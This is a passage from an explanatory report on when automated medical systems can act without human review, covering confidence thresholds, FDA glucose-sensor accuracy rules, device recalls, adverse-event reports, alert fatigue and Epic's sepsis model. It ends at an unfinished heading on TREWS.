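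Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only an average. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 labelled images and set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. An average of 10% could also mean that the software misses a tenth of every polyp or all of one polyp in ten. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss among the worst cases, under the same assumptions.

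The clinic's 5% limit applies to all its cases, including those the program refers to a person. If the program acts on only a fifth of them, a quarter of its actions could be wrong. Limiting selective risk directly is harder, because raising the threshold can increase it. If a program acts on ten cases and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a higher threshold leaves four cases, including the wrong one, the risk is 25%. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) therefore use Learn-then-Test in *Adapt or Calibrate?*. This method tests a list of possible thresholds and, with 95% probability, picks one that keeps selective risk below the limit, again provided the cases are exchangeable.

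### Why average accuracy is not enough

People using Control-IQ in its main trial spent 1.6% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. A sensor that was wrong during all of that time and right otherwise would be more than 98% accurate, yet it would fail whenever the wearer was in danger from low blood sugar.

The rules for sensors that feed automatic insulin dosing therefore set separate requirements for each glucose range. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets them out as section 862.1355 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The agency first classified a sensor under them, the Dexcom G6, in March 2018. Manufacturers must compare sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. In adults, the results must meet these requirements:

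| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Required agreement with blood | Limit on gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Whole range | More than 87% within 20% | None |

Each percentage applies to the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so the share that the study observes has to be higher, especially if the study is small. The rules also limit errors that could reverse a treatment decision:

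- When the sensor reads below 70, no matching blood value may be above 180.
- When the sensor reads above 180, no matching blood value may be below 70.
- No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is really falling by more than 2. The same limit applies to readings that show a fall during a real rise.

Gross errors need their own limits because a low average error doesn't rule them out. Suppose one sensor is wrong by 12 mg/dL at every reading, while another is exact 99 times out of 100 and reads 240 mg/dL too high the other time, for an average error of only 2.4 mg/dL. With the correction doses in the earlier pump example, the first sensor's error moves the wearer's glucose by only about 7 mg/dL. The second sensor may show 300 when the true value is 60, and the resulting dose could kill the wearer. A person who felt shaky might doubt that reading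 and check it, but a pump would dose from it without checking.

The FDA's limits still allow harmful errors. A pump gets 288 readings a day, so a gross-error rate just under 1% allows almost three bad readings daily. Over ten days that is about 29 bad readings, which could be scattered or could occur in a row for more than two hours. The errors that the FDA bans completely only have to be absent from the manufacturer's study. A study with 3,000 low readings could find no forbidden error even if the true rate were one in 1,000. The pump therefore still needs dose limits, even with an approved sensor.

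Manufacturers must also show that common medicines and foods do not distort the readings too much, and that the sensor has no clinically significant gaps in its data. *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy* (Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024) calls this the strictest accuracy standard of any regulator and lists six sensors that met it. Users of some other sensors must confirm a reading with a finger-prick test before they change their treatment.

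### Three ways confidence misleads

A confidence score that works in one group can fail in another. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 3,888 brain-scan images from patients treated for brain tumours and from healthy volunteers. Each model decided whether an image showed a tumour or other gross abnormality and stated its confidence.

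Among the patients, 70% of the images showed an abnormality, and 17% of the "tumour" answers from Google's Gemma-4-12B were wrong. If only 10% of the images had shown one, 81% of those answers would have been wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity. The model's confidence averaged 97% for both correct and incorrect "tumour" answers, so it didn't help identify the errors. In all eight models, the relationship between confidence and correctness reversed between patients and volunteers. Differences in scanners and image processing may have contributed.

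Confidence can also stay high when an input is wrong but plausible. A sensor reading of 65 looks the same whether the wearer's glucose is 65 or 130, and falsely low readings led to a recall of glucose sensors in 2025. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a similar problem by replacing medical images with unrelated photographs. On one question set, when an answer stayed the same after the swap, none of the confidence estimators they had trained gave it a lower score. A second, independent measurement is a better safeguard. The Paris defibrillators, for example, check for a clean signal before they advise a shock.

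A confidence score reflects only the facts the system receives. A program may be right for 97% of patients whose records look the same and still harm one whose record omits a new drug prescribed at another clinic. Missing patient data is a concern in Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested models on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 stated an average confidence of 81% and was right 83% of the time. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence fell to 69%, and an 80% confidence threshold would have blocked about three-quarters of its wrong answers. GPT-4o chose the option 38% of the time but gave more than twice as many high-confidence wrong answers as GPT-5.

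The wording of the option to decline also affects how often a model chooses it. According to *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 declined more than half the time on one set of clinical questions when declining meant rejecting all the other answers, but only 25% of the time when it meant admitting it didn't know. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models an explicit way to decline helped far more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

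Models also differ in how much information they require before making a decision. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients, revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the evidence about each. The models could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or refer the case to a clinician. At least two chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more for half the patients. A hospital that changes its model may therefore change which patients are referred to a clinician.

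### How well language models judge their own answers

On exam questions, some models' stated confidence is now fairly close to their accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical questions each, across 20 specialties. The expected calibration error was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so a good overall figure can hide poor calibration in one specialty.

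ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished general questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. Guessing among four options with an honest 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five models did worse than honest guessing. The human comparison is weak, since it rests on one person who had a minute per question.

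Some newer models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

If a model gives 98% to nearly every answer, no threshold can separate the good answers from the bad. Recalibration can lower the scores, but as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out, it doesn't change coverage at a given error rate if the cases stay in the same order.

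*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers an explanation for the poor ranking. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC for correctness of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities.

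Token probabilities are not always available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for that reason in 2024, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-5.

### Whether this confidence can carry a gate

The best evidence in favour is GPT-4o's result on the licensing questions, where a gate based on token probability accepted about 72% of answers with a 2% error rate. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) also found that raising the threshold on a confidence score computed from repeated rounds of prompting made recommendations more accurate but reduced coverage.

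Results on medical images are much worse. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues checked every possible threshold against the correct answers for the patients' scans and found none that limited errors to 5% for any of the eight models. With a 10% error limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the images and the other models at most 2.5%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine ways of computing confidence with five models and could not certify any threshold at a 5% error limit. At a 20% limit, the best methods certified about half the answers from each of the three most accurate models on one set of scan questions. A fixed cut-off of 0.8, which a hospital might choose without any testing, gave error rates above 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations where it accepted any answers. Using 1,000 labelled local questions, half of them to retrain the confidence estimator, raised certified coverage across the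 five models from 6.8% to 37.6%.

The models in these image studies were fairly small and often wrong, which limited how many reliable answers a gate could let through. Stronger models may do better. But exam questions normally include the relevant facts and one correct option, so good results on them may not carry over to a clinic.

A language model's stated confidence is therefore too weak a basis for an unreviewed action that is hard to undo. For a narrow task, an organization could use a computed score to decide which cases skip review if it tests the score on its own recent cases and sets a separate limit on gross errors, as the FDA does for glucose sensors. With a threshold fixed in advance, about 300 accepted cases without a mistake are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The organization would need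 to test again after changing the model, the equipment or the patients it serves.

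## What recalls and adverse-event reports show

Testing before sale cannot reveal every fault in a device that hundreds of thousands of people will use for years. In the United States, a public list of recalls and a public database of adverse-event reports cover what happens after sale. Both are more useful for learning how devices fail than for estimating how often they do.

A recall need not take anything off the market. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, give the legal definition: a company removes or corrects a product that, in the FDA's view, violates the law and would justify legal action. The correction can be a software update or a new warning in the manual. Companies start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one if a company fails to act. The agency then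 assigns a class:

- Class I: the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause harm.

A recall's class depends on how likely the harm is as well as how severe, so a fault that could kill someone may still be Class II.

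### What a report proves

The FDA collects adverse-event reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors, patients and carers can report voluntarily.

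An adverse-event report shows that somebody suspected a device, but it does not prove that the device caused the harm. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Two were filed as deaths, both by the manufacturer of the same blood glucose meter, but neither user's family had blamed the meter. In another case, a company reported an injury after its heart-scan analysis missed a patient's disease, then traced the mistake to a human analyst. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and about a third had no date.

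MAUDE cannot give a failure rate either. Leaving aside reports of harm that the device did not cause,

reports = number of users × problems per user × share of problems reported

and the database supplies only the left-hand side. Suppose pump A has 300 reports and pump B has 100. If A has 100,000 users and B has 20,000, then B has more reports per user (0.5% against 0.3%). If users of A report half of their problems and users of B only a tenth, the true rates are 0.6% and 5%. The pump with a third as many reports would then fail about eight times as often.

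The share of problems reported can also change over time. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2026), which uses MAUDE to study a treatment for high blood pressure, warns of "stimulated reporting", in which outside attention prompts people to report more.

Recall counts have similar problems. *FDA Insulin Pump Recalls* (Chen, 2026), a trade analysis, attributes 83 of 156 insulin-pump recall records to Medtronic, but Medtronic also has the most users and the longest history. The search behind that total missed all seven Omnipod records because the FDA lists the Omnipod as an "insulin management system".

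### Broken wires and false lows

A defibrillator lead is the wire that carries the heart's signal to an implanted defibrillator and the shock back to the heart. In October 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads because some were breaking. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), a letter to doctors, reported that about 268,000 had been implanted worldwide. FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Sprint Fidelis Cardiac Leads* adds that 172,000 of them were in the United States.

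The type of error depended on where the wire broke. About 90% of the confirmed fractures were in the conductors that sense the heartbeat. A break there can produce electrical noise, which the defibrillator counts as very fast heartbeats, and it may then shock a conscious patient repeatedly. The other 10% were in the conductor that delivers the shock, so the device might recognize fibrillation but be unable to treat it. In either case, the patient could be harmed even if the classifier followed its rules correctly.

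Early counts understated how often Medtronic's defibrillator leads failed. Medtronic had confirmed 665 fractures, about one for every 400 leads, and named five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. Leads returned by doctors suggested a 30-month failure rate of 0.8%, but Medtronic warned that this figure left out failed leads that nobody had returned. Its remote monitoring of about 25,000 leads gave a rate of 2.3%. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* (Bracke and van Gelder, 2015) cites five-year failure rates of 9.1% in Medtronic's own data and 16.8% among 3,126 Canadian patients.

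Removing the leads carried a 1.4% to 7.3% risk of death or further surgery, according to published studies, so Medtronic advised leaving working leads in place. It told doctors to set the defibrillator to wait for at least 18 fast beats out of 24, and to turn on an alert for changes in the lead's electrical resistance.

Resistance is measured separately from the heart signal, so it can reveal a broken wire, or lead. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrillator* examined 94 patients whose leads had failed. Three of the 35 patients with a lead alert received inappropriate shocks (9%), compared with 16 of the 59 without one (27%). Those without an alert also received more shocks each, an average of 11 compared with one. This was a small retrospective study at a single centre, so other differences between the patients may have contributed.

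A manufacturing fault made some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors show glucose levels below the true value, a failure that was harder to notice. Abbott warned customers on November 24, 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that about 3 million sensors in the United States were affected. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths that Abbott had reported by January 7, 2026. FDA classified the recall as Class I in February 2026.

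These numbers can't be used to calculate a risk per sensor. All seven deaths occurred outside the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review, so they can't be counted against the 3 million American sensors. Each sensor lasts about two weeks, and one person may have worn several. An earlier alert, republished in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, listed 736 injuries as of mid-November. The 124 reports added since then could reflect new injuries, late reports of old ones or the publicity around the recall.

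The FDA says the harm comes from the treatment decisions users make themselves. A user who sees a falsely low blood sugar reading may eat sugar they do not need, or skip or delay insulin. If this continues long enough, their blood sugar can become dangerously high.

In the cases the FDA describes, a person decided on treatment after reading the sensor. This gave little protection because the person saw the same false number that an automated pump would have used. A pump relying on that sensor would also have withheld insulin.

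A finger-prick test provides new information, and the FDA advises one when a reading does not match the user's symptoms. But someone whose blood sugar is moderately high may feel nothing unusual and see no reason to check. The accuracy study that a sensor must pass before sale cannot detect a fault that enters production later. Patients with a broken Fidelis lead were in a better position to object because they were often wide awake when the shock came, which the defibrillator could not detect.

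### Insulin pumps: wrong doses and stopped delivery

Several insulin-pump recalls were added to the FDA's public record in 2026. Some involved pumps that delivered the wrong amount of insulin, and others involved pumps that stopped delivering insulin or stopped adjusting it automatically.

| Pump | Fault | Effect on the wearer's insulin | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | Tubing tears inside the pump | Some insulin leaks away before it reaches the body | I |
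| Tandem Mobi | Software wrongly detects a broken vibration motor | Delivery stops | I |
| MiniMed 770G | The pump's height changes the pressure in the tubing | Too much if the pump is high, too little if it is low | II |
| iLet | Sensor readings arrive late | Automatic corrections and suspensions stop, but background and meal doses continue | II |
| iLet | Icons on the lock screen still work | An unauthorized person can order a meal dose or stop delivery | II |

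The Omnipod's alarm detects the rise in pressure that a blockage causes, so a leak does not set it off. The software counts the leaked dose as delivered. If the wearer's glucose then rises, the software orders more insulin, which may also leak. Chen reports that the fault affected about 1.5% of the pumps Insulet had distributed. The analysis lists 18 serious adverse events and no deaths, but elsewhere mentions several dozen cases of ketoacidosis, so the true number of serious events is unclear.

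Tandem's Mobi recall involved a classifier's false positive in the pump's check of its own parts, not in the software that calculates doses. When the check wrongly detected a vibration motor failure, the pump stopped delivering insulin without human review. It also lost contact with the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the wearer might not realize that delivery had stopped. According to Chen, the recall covered more than 17,700 pumps in the United States, with 281 adverse events, four injuries and no deaths. Tandem corrected the fault with a remote software update.

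A pump self-check that can stop insulin delivery needs the same scrutiny as any other trigger. If the pump can still deliver insulin safely, a suspected fault in its vibration motor calls for another kind of warning and perhaps a replacement.

The iLet pump had a milder response to late readings, switching to its fallback mode for use without a sensor, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026). It kept giving background insulin and any meal doses the wearer requested, but it no longer corrected high glucose or held back insulin for low glucose unless the wearer entered a blood reading by hand. Wearers who relied on those adjustments could develop severely high or low glucose. The record covers 1,080 pumps and attributes the fault to how the company controlled software changes.

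A MiniMed pump could calculate the right dose of insulin and still deliver too much, because gravity pushes extra insulin into the wearer when the pump sits well above where the tubing enters the body. The possible results include coma and death. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) lists 95,704 pumps of that model and reports that the same effect occurs across Medtronic's MiniMed range. Medtronic's correction was an instruction not to place the pump more than 14 inches above the tubing's entry point, which leaves the wearer to prevent the error.

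The lock-screen fault could let an unauthorized person use the pump. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump, iLet Dosing Decision Software* (2026) warns that this person could announce a meal and cause severe low blood sugar. The dosing software would be working correctly, but with false information about a meal.

None of these five recalls describes a dosing program that received an accurate, timely reading and chose the wrong dose.

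### External defibrillators that did not work

An external defibrillator can also fail to work when a rescuer needs it. In January 2015 the FDA announced that manufacturers would need premarket approval for these devices and could no longer rely on substantial equivalence to an older model.

The agency had received about 72,000 reports of failures between January 2005 and September 2014. Since 2005, manufacturers had carried out 111 recalls covering more than two million devices. Many of the problems came from design and manufacturing, including poor control of parts from outside suppliers. Premarket approval addresses those problems more directly than another test of the rhythm classifier would, because it includes a review of how the company makes the device.

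Manufacturers must report a serious malfunction even if it turns up in a routine check with no patient present, so the 72,000 reports are not a count of failed rescues. When a device fails during a rescue and the patient dies, it is hard to know whether the failure caused the death, because many people in cardiac arrest die even after a prompt shock.

Device reliability still limits what a good classifier can achieve. The model in the Paris study recognized 94.9% of ventricular fibrillation. If a device with that sensitivity failed in 5% of rescues, it would correctly call for a shock in only about 90% of the cases that needed one.

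### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Companies have recalled a small share of the medical devices that the FDA lists as using AI. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) by November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Ren, Zheng and colleagues found recalls for 43 of 903 (4.8%) by the end of August 2024 (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

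An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), put the share of AI devices recalled at 5.8%, lower than for other devices that took the same route to market. But many of these devices are new, and Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recall events for AI devices occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices on that route.

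Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for the 60 devices in that study because they counted every pairing of a recall with a device, so one fault could count several times. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

The causes that companies gave do not separate classifier errors from other faults:

- Lee and colleagues put 109 of the 182 events down to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. A measurement error may start in a sensor.
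- Chen and colleagues sorted 162 recalls of AI devices and found that software design accounted for 42%, against 7% for all devices on the same route. A software-design fault can be a wrong classification, but it can also be a display that freezes. The companies were still investigating another 23%.

Devices that combine software with hardware seem much more likely to be recalled than standalone software. In Ren and colleagues' sample, companies had recalled 12.1% of the combined devices and 2.1% of the standalone software. After adjustment for other differences, the risk of recall was about four and a half times as high for the combined devices (95% interval 1.9 to 10.7).

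Both studies also examined whether clinical testing before sale reduces recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues describe a higher risk for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the interval around their estimate of 1.39 times the risk runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. Better testing may well prevent recalls, but the newer result is weak evidence that it does.

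Adverse-event reports about AI devices involve very few products. The glucose meter mentioned above and a machine that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined. Some of the reports about the meter described user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip.

*From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. Problems acquiring data contributed to 82% of the reports, largely because of mechanical and electrical failures in one model of mammography machine. Wrong results from an algorithm were the main problem in only 25 reports. Only 18 reports were about people's mistakes in using a device, but ten of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device faults.

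These studies are weak evidence about machines that act without review. Of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, 692 were radiology devices, and most radiology software gives its findings to a doctor, who decides what to do.

### Classifier errors that are not malfunctions

Classifier errors look rare in recalls and reports compared with broken wires, leaks and faulty software, but the reporting rules make classifier errors hard to see. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate are ill, the program is badly calibrated, but no single case shows that.

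Implanted defibrillators show how much recalls and adverse-event reports can miss, because researchers have studied their wrong shocks directly. Fleeman and Aleong cite a study of 1,570 wrong shocks in which most came from misread fast rhythms and only 8.5% from noise, artefacts and misread electrical signals. Misread fast rhythms also caused most of the wrong shocks in MADIT II. A defibrillator that misreads a fast rhythm while following its programmed rules is working as designed, so there may be nothing to recall.

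Figures in Bracke and van Gelder allow a rough comparison between wrong shocks caused by misclassification and those caused by lead failure. Even with the cautious settings in PREPARE and MADIT-RIT, 3.6% and 3.0% of patients received a wrong shock in the first year, mostly because of misclassified rhythms. Across several studies of the Fidelis and the Riata, another lead with a safety warning, lead failure caused wrong shocks in 0.7% to 3.6% of all patients with those leads. The periods and patients differed, but ordinary misclassification was at least as common a cause of wrong shocks as one of the best-known hardware failures in cardiology.

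Companies can also correct a classifier without a recall. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Lee and colleagues left out updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count would miss any classifier errors those updates fixed.

An accurate classifier therefore does not make an automatic action safe if its sensor is wrong or its output does not reach the patient as intended. Human review helps with such faults only if the reviewer has other information. The record cannot show that classifiers themselves rarely err, although the counts may suggest it.

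To measure how often errors occur, researchers need to follow a known group of patients and count the errors. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (2026) does this for a newer defibrillator whose lead lies outside the heart and blood vessels. In an earlier trial, 9.8% of patients had received a wrong shock within a year, most often because the device counted signals from the heart's upper chambers as extra beats. Medtronic added software to recognize those signals, and the rate in ordinary use was 7.1%. More experienced doctors and better placement of the lead probably account for some of the improvement.

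## Alert fatigue: what happens when every case goes to a person

Since testing cannot remove every error, a cautious designer might let a classifier only alert a person, who then decides what to do. In April 2026 the FDA cleared a program limited in this way. It predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and shows the flag "Sepsis Risk High" in the patient's record. Clinicians are not supposed to rely on the flag alone.

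Sending every case to a person works only if people respond to the alerts. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after receiving many that are false or unimportant. E, the expected harm from a reviewer's errors, was fixed in the cost rule, but each needless alert can raise E for later alerts.

### Overload and distrust

Alert fatigue has two proposed causes. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they have time or attention for. The other is learned distrust, in which people stop believing a source that is usually wrong, even when they have time for its alerts. Extra staff would relieve overload but would not restore trust, which requires more accurate alerts.

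Distrust of an alarm can be reasonable and still dangerous. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) mention probability matching, the habit of responding to a signal about as often as it is correct. If an alarm is correct one time in five, someone who matches that rate exactly answers one alarm in five. Unless they can tell which alarms are correct, they miss four-fifths of the emergencies it detects.

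Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance.

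The study counts uninformative alerts as a form of overload, but distrust could explain its finding about repeated alerts at least as well. After clinicians had rejected a reminder, they rejected 88% of its repeats, and for drug warnings the figure was 99.9%. Getting used to an alert seemed to matter less. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

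Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described reading an alert properly the first time and dismissing it automatically after that.

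### Bedside alarms

Intensive care has some of the highest alarm rates. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of bedside-monitor alarms were false and nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear an alarm every two to five minutes throughout a 12-hour shift.

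An alarm can also be accurate but useless, for example when a patient's oxygen dips and recovers on its own. An international standard therefore calls an alarm actionable only if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a decline. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet that definition.

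The problem also occurs on ordinary wards that use wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from these devices. Their effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored the alarms or turned them off.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites FDA figures of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004, and 73 alarm-related deaths in a four-month survey in 2010. These counts don't show whether a faster response would have saved these patients, and they leave out patients whom alarms saved.

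### Drug warnings

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or an interaction with another medicine. The doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates of 46% to 96%. Reviewers who checked the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

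Doctors may override a warning and still act on it, so a high override rate does not prove that they are careless. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. In 33% of overrides, the most common reason was that they would monitor the patient as the warning recommended. In another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose. If they did so, many of the overridden warnings had worked.

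But some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction warnings in primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Many unimportant warnings had already been screened out, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Prescribers who overrode less often may have made fewer such mistakes.

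### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis seems well suited to alerts because prompt antibiotics can save lives, early signs are easy to miss, and a clinician can examine the patient before treating. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis cases it caught, only 183 were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so even correct alerts were usually about patients whose doctors were already treating them.

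The numbers were worse over a shorter period. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours. Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives. That is true, but the model missed 67% of cases even at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one.

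Conditions outside the model can also change the number of alerts. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in Epic sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The new version performed better than the original at every site and threshold. In the cases it caught, it typically gave warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

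The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so the same score meant different things in different hospitals. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time, who made up 10% to 30% of cases. Counting those cases as missed lowers a sensitivity of 60% to between 42% and 54%.

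### From accuracy to minutes of attention

Wong and colleagues give the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity at each site, which is enough to estimate the work of checking alerts. The table includes only the first alert for each patient. Its figures are for a hypothetical hospital that sees 100 new patients per shift and takes ten minutes to check each alert.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
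|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases per 1,000 patients | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Cases caught at 60% sensitivity | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| False alerts | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| Alerts per shift | 19 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Minutes of checking per case caught | 76 | 39 | 38 | 46 |

At Michigan, staff would spend about three hours per shift on these checks and find two or three patients with sepsis. That may well be worthwhile for a disease that often kills. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can trigger repeated alerts. If staff check every score above the threshold, they face 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. At ten minutes per alert, that takes three and a half to six hours per case.

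Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on the method of counting. They ran the second version of the model without local tuning in three Massachusetts hospitals, and ran it silently so that its alerts could not influence clinicians. When they counted each patient once, the model gave six false alerts for every true one and had an AUROC of 0.86. When they counted each prediction against the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, it gave 24 false alerts for every true one and the AUROC fell to 0.62.

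### TREWS

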